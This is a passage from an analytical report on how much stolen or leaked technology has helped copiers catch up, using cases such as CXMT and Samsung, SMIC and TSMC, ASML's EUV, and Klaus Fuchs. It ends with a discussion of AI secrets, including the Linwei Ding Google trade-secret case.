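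The speed-up depends on how long CXMT would have taken to develop a working recipe itself. Samsung took five years. Mansfield found that imitators took, on average, 70 percent as long as the innovator, which would be three and a half years in this case. If CXMT had started when it was founded in June 2016, it would have finished in June 2021 at Samsung's pace, or in December 2019 at the average imitator's. But it seems to have had the recipe by about October 2016.

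The saving also depends on how much of the factory work CXMT could have done while its research continued. If it could have done all of it, the first chips would have appeared as soon as the research ended. If the factory work had to wait for a finished recipe, every month of missing research would have delayed the chips by a month. Measured against the 2019 start of production, this gives four estimates:

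| | Research takes five years | Research takes three and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work runs alongside research | 1 year 9 months saved | 3 months saved |
| Factory work waits for the recipe | 4 years 8 months saved | 3 years 2 months saved |

The four cases average about two and a half years, though there is no reason to think they are equally likely. A new company would probably have been slower than Samsung, which had made DRAM for more than thirty years, and that suggests a higher number. But CXMT's engineers could lawfully have used their general experience, and they had already written down most of the steps.

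Nanya, a small Taiwanese DRAM maker, is a rough comparison for CXMT. It had licensed earlier processes from Micron, then developed its own 10-nanometre-class process, and chips made with it reached customers in about 2022. Nanya had far more experience than CXMT but much less money. Nanya's timing also suggests that CXMT started two or three years early.

The prosecutors' own date suggests the leak had a smaller effect. If CXMT needed until 2023 to mass-produce these chips, it took nearly seven years from its founding even with the leaked recipe, longer than Samsung had spent on the original research. The main obstacle would then have been getting the factory to work, and CXMT might have worked out much of the recipe itself in that time.

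CXMT has since reached newer processes but has not caught up. Hana Securities estimated in *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026) that most of CXMT's production used a process equivalent to "1z", the third generation of the 10-nanometre class. Samsung began producing 1z chips in the second half of 2019, and the leading companies have since introduced three more generations. CXMT acknowledged in its prospectus that its manufacturing technology still trailed that of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

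CXMT looks closer to the frontier in its finished products than in its manufacturing process. *China's CXMT Revenue Soars 10-Fold… Rapidly Closing the Gap* (Choi, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was mass-producing LPDDR6, the newest type of memory for phones. A company can meet a new product standard with an older manufacturing process, though its chips will usually be larger.

Prosecutors say the leak also gave CXMT a foundation for its work on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that AI processors need. The Hana analysts thought CXMT was probably developing the HBM3E generation for production in 2027. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT would be about three years behind if it kept to that schedule. The analysts also expected the share of CXMT's chips for these stacks that worked to be much smaller than the industry norm. The 2016 recipe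 may have helped CXMT learn to make ordinary DRAM, but it did not contain the methods for stacking chips.

### Licences, state money and foreign machines

CXMT also bought technology lawfully. Its executives said in 2019 that it had obtained more than ten million documents from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that had gone bankrupt ten years earlier. That December it licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda and its former parent, Infineon, and in 2020 it signed a licence with the American company Rambus. These deals gave CXMT a legal basis for selling DRAM and useful older engineering work. But Qimonda's most advanced process was 46 nanometres, so its files could not have supplied settings for an 18-nanometre process.

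The Chinese state provided much of CXMT's funding. The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking 'K-Semiconductor' Technology* reports that a local government invested 2.6 trillion won to set up the company. According to CXMT's answers to the Shanghai stock exchange, in 长鑫科技 (2025), a company owned by the city of Hefei built the early factories and provided loans or guarantees, while CXMT concentrated on research. The city's company handed over the buildings in November 2018. Hefei gave up control of CXMT in November 2020 to attract private investors. China's national chip fund and the province of Anhui also own shares.

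This support let CXMT survive losses of 41.5 billion yuan between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025, which would have closed most new companies. Its buildings and equipment were then worth 172 billion yuan on its books, roughly twenty times what Samsung had spent developing the stolen process. CXMT also spent 15.2 billion yuan on its own research from 2022 to 2024, nearly twice what Samsung had spent on the process. So even if the stolen process saved CXMT all of Samsung's research costs, that was a small part of what it needed to become a large manufacturer.

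CXMT bought most of its machines from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, which sold similar machines to Samsung. This made the stolen recipe more useful to CXMT than the Siemens and Toshiba designs had been to East German engineers, whose equipment did not fit them. Prosecutors said CXMT still had to adjust and test the settings on its own machines. By the time the United States restricted sales of equipment for DRAM at 18 nanometres and below in October 2022, CXMT had been producing chips for three years.

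### CXMT's market share and Samsung's losses

CXMT's share of worldwide DRAM sales rose from 3.97 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to the prospectus, to 7.67 percent in the fourth, according to 王 (2026) in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. It reached 10 percent for the first time in 2026, Cho (2026) reported that September in *"We'll Pay Five Times Your Annual Salary"… China's CXMT Targets Samsung Nix*.

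CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was eight times that of a year earlier, and it made a profit of 24.8 billion yuan. A worldwide memory shortage, driven by AI, had raised prices and sent customers to CXMT while the larger companies concentrated on HBM, as DIGITIMES noted in November 2026. We can't attribute this rise to a leak nine years earlier, but the leak may have allowed CXMT to have factories running when the shortage came.

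The Hana analysts expected CXMT to be able to process 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with about 385,000 for Micron. Micron had 21 percent of the market in 2024, about twice CXMT's share in 2026. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but it suggests that CXMT earns much less from each wafer, as we would expect from a company with an older process and few HBM sales.

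Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won of sales in 2024, based on changes in market share. This seems too high, because CXMT's entire revenue that year was 24.2 billion yuan, or about 4.6 trillion won, and some of those sales must have come at the expense of SK Hynix and Micron. Extra supply from CXMT may also have pushed down Samsung's prices, but a calculation from market shares would not measure that. The prosecutors' larger estimate, at least tens of trillions of won in damage to Samsung and others, includes future losses and is even harder to check.

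CXMT had 7,491 research staff in 2026, up more than 60 percent from a year earlier and equal to 78 percent of SK Hynix's research staff. A team of that size can do much more of its own development than the small group that arrived in Hefei in 2016, so old Samsung files probably matter less to the company now.

### The SK Hynix leaks

The Korean prosecutors say CXMT also obtained DRAM technology from SK Hynix through a supplier, and that this sped up CXMT's development further. They have not published an estimate of how much. Suppliers are a common weak point because their staff work inside the factories of several competing companies. Edaily describes a case that emerged in 2012, in which employees of a testing-equipment supplier leaked Samsung and LG screen technology to Chinese companies.

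A separate SK Hynix leak seems to have given Chinese manufacturers little help. An employee at the company's office in China printed or photographed documents about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras. He disclosed some of the information in a job application to a Chinese company in 2022, but the details in an application can't replace a full manufacturing process. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, among the companies he approached. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence. *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (Reuters, 2026) adds that he admitted the charges and that SK Hynix recovered most of the material.

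### Fujian Jinhua and Micron

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was founded in the same year as CXMT and also wanted to make DRAM. It paid UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop the manufacturing process. UMC gave the project to Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and Chen hired two more people from Micron. American prosecutors alleged that one of them had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before he left. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in 2017, employees hid notes, storage drives and a laptop.

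In October 2018, before the courts had ruled, the US government barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. American engineers left the new factory, UMC suspended the project, and Jinhua did not start mass production around that time as planned. Two days after the restriction, the Justice Department published charges against both companies and valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

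UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it took part in the theft. UMC's admission about its own employees did not establish what Jinhua, its customer, knew, so the two outcomes are compatible. Micron had already settled its civil disputes with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in 2023. The acquittal did not automatically lift the export restrictions.

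The Jinhua case is better evidence of the importance of equipment than of the value of leaked secrets. Jinhua had a new factory and a process that probably drew on Micron's work, but it lost access to American equipment and support before it could show whether the process worked. UMC was developing a 32-nanometre-class process for Jinhua, which would have put Jinhua about seven years behind the leaders in 2018 even if everything had gone to plan. By late 2024 the trade press was reporting cheap Jinhua memory chips of an old type, DDR4, that the leading companies were phasing out.

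CXMT avoided Jinhua's fate partly because Korean investigators did not find its copy of the recipe until 2022. CXMT also bought patents and publicised its Qimonda documents soon after Jinhua collapsed, so it had a lawful explanation for its technology by the time it began selling chips.

### SMIC and TSMC

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was founded in Shanghai in 2000. TSMC sued it in 2003, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring confidential documents. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using TSMC's secrets. A California jury found in November 2009 that SMIC had misused most of the secrets in dispute. Within a week SMIC settled for another $200 million in cash and about 8 percent of its shares, and its founder, Richard Chang,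 resigned.

The 2005 settlement left TSMC's allegations unproven, but a jury accepted many of them in 2009. SMIC also had lawful sources of expertise. It licensed processes from Chartered in Singapore and later from IBM, and many of its managers had already had long careers in Taiwan and the United States.

Whatever SMIC took helped it to start quickly. It was roughly two years behind TSMC in the early 2000s, when both were introducing 130-nanometre chips. It then fell further behind, as the dates at which each company began production show:

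| Process generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021 | About 3 years |
| 5-nanometre class | 2020 | 2025 | About 5 years |

SMIC's improvement at 7 nanometres followed its hiring of Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who had since worked for Samsung, as joint chief executive in 2017. In a December 2020 letter offering to resign, Liang wrote that his team had developed every generation from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, work that takes most companies ten or more. He was defending his record in a quarrel with the board, but the production dates roughly support him. No court has found that he brought stolen files to SMIC. His case suggests that an experienced leader can help a chipmaker more than the documents in the earlier lawsuits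 did.

SMIC's progress slowed again because it can't buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC has used since 2019. SMIC draws its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The analysis firm TechInsights found in December 2025 that SMIC's newest process was still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres.

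### Former ASML staff and China's EUV machine

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell one to China. Inside each machine, a laser strikes about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a hot plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A series of extremely smooth mirrors directs this light onto the wafer.

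People have taken ASML's secrets at least twice, though neither known theft included a whole EUV machine. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen software that corrects distortions in printed chip patterns. A court later entered a judgment of $845 million against XTAL, which had gone bankrupt. The founders had links to a similar company in Beijing, but ASML objected to describing the case as Chinese government espionage. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data, and said the theft was not material to its business. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the employee had gone to work for Huawei.

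China's largest gain has probably come from hiring. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Some of the recruits worked under false names, and signing bonuses reached several million yuan. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, while about 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team had particular trouble with the precise mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

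ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, 24 years before the Chinese one, and its customers sold the first chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. If China meets the later date, it will be about eleven years behind in using the technology, but will have gone from prototype to chips in five years instead of ASML's eighteen. Former ASML engineers would deserve some of the credit for the faster pace, since they already knew which approaches had failed, but suppliers and researchers have also learned a great deal since 2001.

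### The TSMC 2-nanometre case

In August 2025 prosecutors in Taiwan charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the most advanced in the world. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making machines. Prosecutors alleged that he persuaded two engineers still at TSMC to let him photograph confidential documents, so that his new employer could improve its etching machines and win orders from TSMC. They sought a 14-year prison sentence for Chen, and in December they charged the subsidiary as well. Tokyo Electron said its own investigation found no sign that the information had gone to anyone else.

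No Chinese manufacturer is known to have received anything in the TSMC case, so unlike the others, it is not evidence of what China gained. TSMC's monitoring detected the unusual access to its files while the alleged scheme was still under way, whereas Samsung's recipe was in use for about six years before investigators found the photographs.

### The cases compared

| Recipient and owner | What was taken, and how | What the recipient already had | Lag before and after |
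|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, from Samsung | 18-nanometre-class recipe; hired staff, handwritten notes and photographs | State money, Qimonda files, experienced Korean engineers | No production in 2016; 3.6 years behind at its 2019 start, or about 7 by the prosecutors' date |
| Fujian Jinhua, from Micron | DRAM files; UMC admitted theft by its staff, Jinhua was acquitted | State money, a new factory, UMC's engineers | No production in 2016; planned to start about 7 years behind, then stalled |
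| SMIC, from TSMC | Process secrets; hired staff (jury verdict in 2009) | Licensed processes, experienced managers | About 2 years in the early 2000s; about 5 in 2025 |
| Chinese EUV project, from ASML | Mainly know-how; hired staff and dismantled machines | Older lithography machines, research institutes | No EUV machine; prototype 24 years after ASML's, chips planned 9 to 11 years after |
| HiSilicon and others, from SK Hynix | Image-sensor documents; a job applicant | Huawei's own chip designers | No known effect |
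| Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, from TSMC | 2-nanometre documents; photographs (alleged) | Its own etching machines | Not a competing chipmaker |

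## Why did some copiers catch up while others fell behind?

Copiers did best when they already understood the technology, hired people with practical experience of it, and could get the necessary machines and materials. Stolen documents let them skip some research, but they still had to learn skills that the documents left out. Copiers that did little research of their own stayed behind as long as the leader kept improving. The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known success, and by most estimates espionage saved that programme between six months and two years.

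### Skills that nobody wrote down

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that comes with practice, spread among physicists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the first one in early 1970. The equipment was cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

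Journals soon published a lot about the laser. Several people tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins traced twelve transfers of know-how, four of which involved people who moved for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

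Some scientists held information back from competitors by answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing. Even willing teachers left things out, because they did not know which details mattered. One laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Other details mattered less than the teachers believed. The instructions for one model gave equations for the shape of its electrodes, which implied that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory could not do this, and Collins thought that asking its neighbours could have saved it about six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

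Collins admitted that a new, experimental technology probably suited his argument unusually well. Written instructions also improved with a later article on the laser, which included scale drawings and part numbers, although the American laboratory that decided to follow it began by phoning the authors. But the delay can be much longer than it was for the laser. Collins describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) Russian measurements on sapphire that Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat, at least partly because they lacked the unwritten technique.

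Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh found a similar pattern in nuclear weapons design when they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie sets out the results in *Knowing Machines*. In 1942 the planners of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, provided space for 43 people. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicists had known most of the necessary physics at the start but had badly underestimated the engineering.

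More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war. Britain then set out to copy the plutonium bomb they had helped design. This took five years, longer than developing the original. The scientists could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

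Lack of skill was only one reason for the delay. Britain spent less than the United States on producing the nuclear material, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie concedes that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that only people trained by an earlier team can build a bomb. In this field, the need for tacit knowledge seems to have made copying slow and expensive, but not impossible.

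### Why copiers need their own research

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a company does research partly to be able to learn from others, because its absorptive capacity depends mostly on what it already knows. A simplified version of their model is

K = R + a × (L + P)

- K is the technical knowledge that a company gains in a given period.
- R is the knowledge from its own research.
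- L is what leaks out of its competitors.
- P is what it can get from universities, suppliers and governments.
- a is its absorptive capacity, between 0 and 1, which rises with R.

Suppose a company steals 100 units of knowledge. It gains 10 units if its absorptive capacity is 0.1, and 70 if its capacity is 0.7. If a company cuts its own research because it can steal instead, it loses some of what that research would have produced and also gets less out of what it steals. East Germany may have run into this problem, since its industries seem to have patented less as the Stasi delivered more stolen information.

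Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested a prediction about research spending. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 companies in the mid-1970s. Basic science is harder to use than applied science because it is not aimed at a company's particular problems. For each extra point of relevance that managers gave a basic science on a seven-point scale, business units spent about 0.19% of sales more on research. For applied sciences, they spent 0.08% of sales less.

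This result fits the theory, but it shows how much companies spent, not how well they used a rival's secrets. Industries that rely on basic science may also do more research for other reasons.

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer be able to tell which new developments matter, and returning becomes more expensive each year. They call this "lockout". Hiring experts helps less than one might expect, because they need time to learn how the company's own equipment and teams work.

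### What a 620-step recipe leaves out

Small gaps in skill matter a great deal in chip-making, because the losses at each step compound. For a process of about 620 equally reliable steps, roughly the length of the Samsung recipe that reached CXMT, the yield would be:

| Success rate at each step | Chips that work |
|---|---|
| 99.99 percent | 94 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 54 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.2 percent |

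A chip factory that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would make almost no working chips. Raising that rate by less than one percentage point would give it about 270 times as many.

A few difficult steps can also lower yield a lot. Suppose a copier reaches 99.9 percent on 560 steps but only 99 percent on the other 60. Its yield is 0.999⁵⁶⁰ × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 31 percent, compared with 54 percent for a factory that reaches 99.9 percent on all 620. Real factories lose fewer chips than this model predicts, because defects tend to cluster on the same chips and memory makers build in spare cells to replace faulty ones, but difficult steps still reduce their yield.

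A recipe may give a temperature and a time, but two machines with the same settings can produce slightly different results, so engineers have to adjust each step until the whole sequence works. A wafer usually takes two or three months to pass through a factory, so they may wait that long to see the full effect of changing an early step. They can learn faster by testing short parts of the process and running many trials at once, but they still have to decide which trials are worth running.

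Engineers who have run the process before can shorten this search. They may recognise a fault from the pattern of bad chips on a wafer, or remember that a promising adjustment failed. They also know where precision is unnecessary, as the laboratory with the banister rail did.

However, each engineer usually knows only part of the process, and the recipe that CXMT's recruits first wrote from memory was apparently incomplete. Documents can fill such gaps, and the engineers know which parts of the documents need the most care. Having both documents and engineers should therefore help a copier more than the sum of what each would add alone.

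### Has complexity made copying harder?

Many scholars of international relations have thought that less developed states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use research that others have paid for. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become too complex for this to work well. They compare two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite far better access to information.

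As in the yield calculation, very small faults can make a whole modern fighter fail because it has so many interacting parts. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis give the example of a single-engine fighter's engine, for which even a 0.1 percent probability of failure is too high. Engineers reach that standard through years of testing. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the Gillis write that a country that steals designs must still go through long and expensive trial and error.

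In *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the journal that had published it, and the Gillis replied.

Germany and China differed in more than the complexity of what they copied, which weakens the comparison between them. Germany before 1914 had some of the world's best steelmakers, shipyards and engineers. China began its stealth programme with a much weaker aircraft industry, so its difficulties may reflect low absorptive capacity as much as complexity. If so, those difficulties should shrink as the industry improves. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. It first flew with Russian engines, but newer J-20s have used Chinese ones since about 2021.

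The Gillis' claim that imitation no longer saves time or money also goes further than their evidence, because complexity makes independent development harder too. If copying a fighter now takes 15 years but designing one from scratch would take 20, the copier still saves five years. The Gillis show convincingly that a country with stolen plans can remain far behind, but that doesn't show how much the theft sped it up.

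### Copying a leader who keeps moving

Even a perfect copy reaches the market late, because the copier has to obtain the plans and get production working while the leader keeps improving. If copying takes three years from the day the leader finishes a product, the copier will be three years behind with every product it copies.

Suppose a leader and a rival start level. The leader brings out a new generation every two years. The rival needs three years for each generation if it works alone, or can copy the leader's with a delay of three years:

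| Generation | Leader | Rival working alone | Rival that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 2 | year 3 | year 5 |
| 3 | year 6 | year 9 | year 9 |
| 6 | year 12 | year 18 | year 15 |

At first the rival does better without copying. Copying saves time only after the third generation, when the rival would otherwise be more than three years behind. By the sixth generation, copying saves three years and keeps the lag from growing, but the rival is no closer to overtaking the leader. To overtake it, the rival would need to improve on what it copies, or the leader would have to slow down.

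Rivals near the frontier are the best able to use a secret, but it saves them less time. One British government laboratory in Collins's study was at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version of the TEA laser, so the Canadians' plans could have saved it no more than about six months.

A thief can avoid some of the delay by stealing plans before the leader has finished. This makes unfinished work especially valuable, although some of it will turn out to be wrong.

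### Missing machines and borrowed designs

Stolen know-how is of little use to a copier that lacks the right equipment, materials or trained staff. East German engineers found that foreign chip designs did not fit their machines, and Fujian Jinhua lost its American suppliers before it could start production. Spies can also supply very little of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists nuclear material, scientists, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project among the requirements.

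Equipment and skill can partly replace each other. SMIC, for example, makes up for its older lithography machines with extra exposures, though this spoils more chips.

A copier also takes on design choices that someone else made for other circumstances. Ryad's designers gained IBM's software by copying its design, but then had to wait for IBM's next announcement. This is less of a problem if the copier can depart from the design once the copy works, which is easier when users have not built years of their own work around it.

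### How much time did Klaus Fuchs save the Soviet Union?

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). The Americans tested the bomb the following month, so the Soviet Union had the plans before the United States had finished developing it.

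The Soviet Union also had physicists who could use the intelligence. Before the German invasion of 1941, Yuli Khariton, who later led the Soviet design team, and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian argues that Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. Fuchs's information about plutonium was especially useful because the Soviet scientists had no samples to measure.

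Good intelligence alone had not been enough. A British report that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but officials did nothing with it at first. They were trying to stop the German army from taking the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. The programme stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945 and Stalin made a Soviet bomb the country's highest priority.

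Secrecy limited what Soviet scientists could do with the stolen material. A physicist who worked for Soviet intelligence after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. Few scientists were allowed to know that such reports existed. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the bomb project, presented their contents as his own suggestions for research, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which draws on Holloway's work. His colleagues admired his intuition and did their own research on his suggestions, which took time but also taught them the subject and could expose false information.

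Khariton said that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. That work was a small part of the Soviet bomb programme, which by 1951 employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in finding and mining uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is as much time as some people think Fuchs's spying saved.

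The estimates of what the spies saved are fairly close together:

- Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, thought they had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.
- The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together.

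These are judgments by people who knew the history, not measurements, and some of them had reputations at stake. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov answered that Soviet physicists deserved it. The scientists admitted, however, that intelligence had helped them avoid false trails.

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. If spying saved six months to two years, the work would otherwise have taken four and a half to six years, so espionage cut the time by between a ninth and a third. The Soviet team still took slightly longer than the original American project.

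Soviet copying worked better for the atomic bomb than for computers, partly because an outdated bomb was still useful. By 1949 the United States had better bombs than the one the Soviets copied, but a working bomb still gave Stalin much of what he wanted. A chipmaker four years behind has to sell its products cheaply, if it can sell them at all. The Soviet Union could also build its first few bombs slowly and at enormous expense, while a chipmaker has to make millions of working chips at a price customers will pay.

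The project soon stopped depending on the American design. Khariton's team had been working on its own design when it chose the American one as the safer option. Beria kept some Soviet improvements out of the first bomb, but the next one, tested in September 1951, included them, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive.

### Which of these conditions hold in AI?

A trained AI model is easier to copy than a chip or a bomb. Every copy of its weights is identical, so there is no equivalent of yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Training code also differs from a chip recipe because a computer carries it out exactly, so the code may already contain much of what a chip engineer would have to learn by practice.

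Training a new model at the frontier still takes practical skill. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers have to find the faults behind these interruptions, choose the training data and notice when a run is going wrong. They have probably published only some of what they know.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in AI training than in a chip factory. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and can return to the last good one, whereas a spoiled wafer is lost. They can also test many ideas on small models within hours or days, although some problems appear only in large ones. A rival AI developer could therefore learn by trial and error faster than a new chipmaker can. A stolen model might also help with the research by writing code and suggesting experiments, which a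 stolen chip recipe could not do.

The leading Chinese developers publish methods that others use, so a lack of skill in applying outside research is unlikely to hold them back. Access to advanced chips could be a greater obstacle, because these are scarce and subject to American export controls. Large training runs need thousands of them, and developers also need them to test ideas and serve customers. Leading developers release new models every few months, so stolen weights may lose much of their value within a year, though a good training method could stay useful for longer.

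These comparisons suggest what to look for in the evidence on AI. If unwritten skill is the main barrier, rivals should gain more from hiring experienced researchers than from stolen files. If chips are the main barrier, rivals should lag behind the leaders even when they know the leaders' methods, especially in the largest training runs. If neither matters much, a company that obtains a leader's methods should catch up within months and stay close.

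## What AI secrets have been stolen or leaked, and what did the takers gain?

The Google engineer Linwei Ding committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets, but no one has found a working system that came from it. People who obtained leaked model weights gained more, running and adapting the models within days or weeks, though none of them matched the leading models that way. The leading developers that keep their language models' weights private have not publicly confirmed any theft of those weights.

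### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading his work notes, many of them copied from internal documents, to a personal account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of them, totalling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

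Large AI models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the work among thousands. Google's documents described how it does this. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not the weights of any model.

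Ding was looking for work in China at the time. According to The Wire China's detailed coverage of the trial, a start-up called Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. That August its chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that an employee's knowledge was not confidential after they left. US law makes roughly the same distinction, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

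After ChatGPT appeared, Ding and Yuan planned to buy many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's, and build a supercomputer that could train a language model. They sought $5 million to $8 million. In April 2023 they met three prominent investment firms, none of which invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on the implementation to judge whether the project was feasible. Ding had copied hundreds of Google's documents by then, but evidently had not turned them into a plan that convinced a specialist.

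Ding left Rongshu that month and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with two full-time employees and one part-time. He won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds founders. Prosecutors alleged that he had sent MiraclePlus a video of Google's technology as his own product, and had made up an email address for a Google vice-president who would vouch for him. In November 2023 MiraclePlus agreed to take 7 percent of Zhisuan, a stake for which it normally paid $300,000. Ding then told an audience in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world had built, or could build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. He proposed in a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

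Google had questioned Ding by video on 8 December about some of his uploads, while he was secretly in China. It closed the case after he signed a statement saying he had deleted its confidential files. Three weeks later, someone told Google about the Beijing presentation. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

### From fourteen convictions to seven

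A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The seven counts of each crime corresponded to seven categories of secrets. The jury deliberated for about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The defence had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them.

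Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him on the "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. The espionage counts also required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, and the timing weakened the prosecutors' case. They had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but he did not meet a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing until autumn 2023, and he applied to a government talent programme after that. He was already courting such partners when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but Chhabria did not think prosecutors had presented that download to the jury as a theft.

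Chhabria also saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, MLex reported. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that Ding's ineptitude and the timing helped undermine the prosecution's case.

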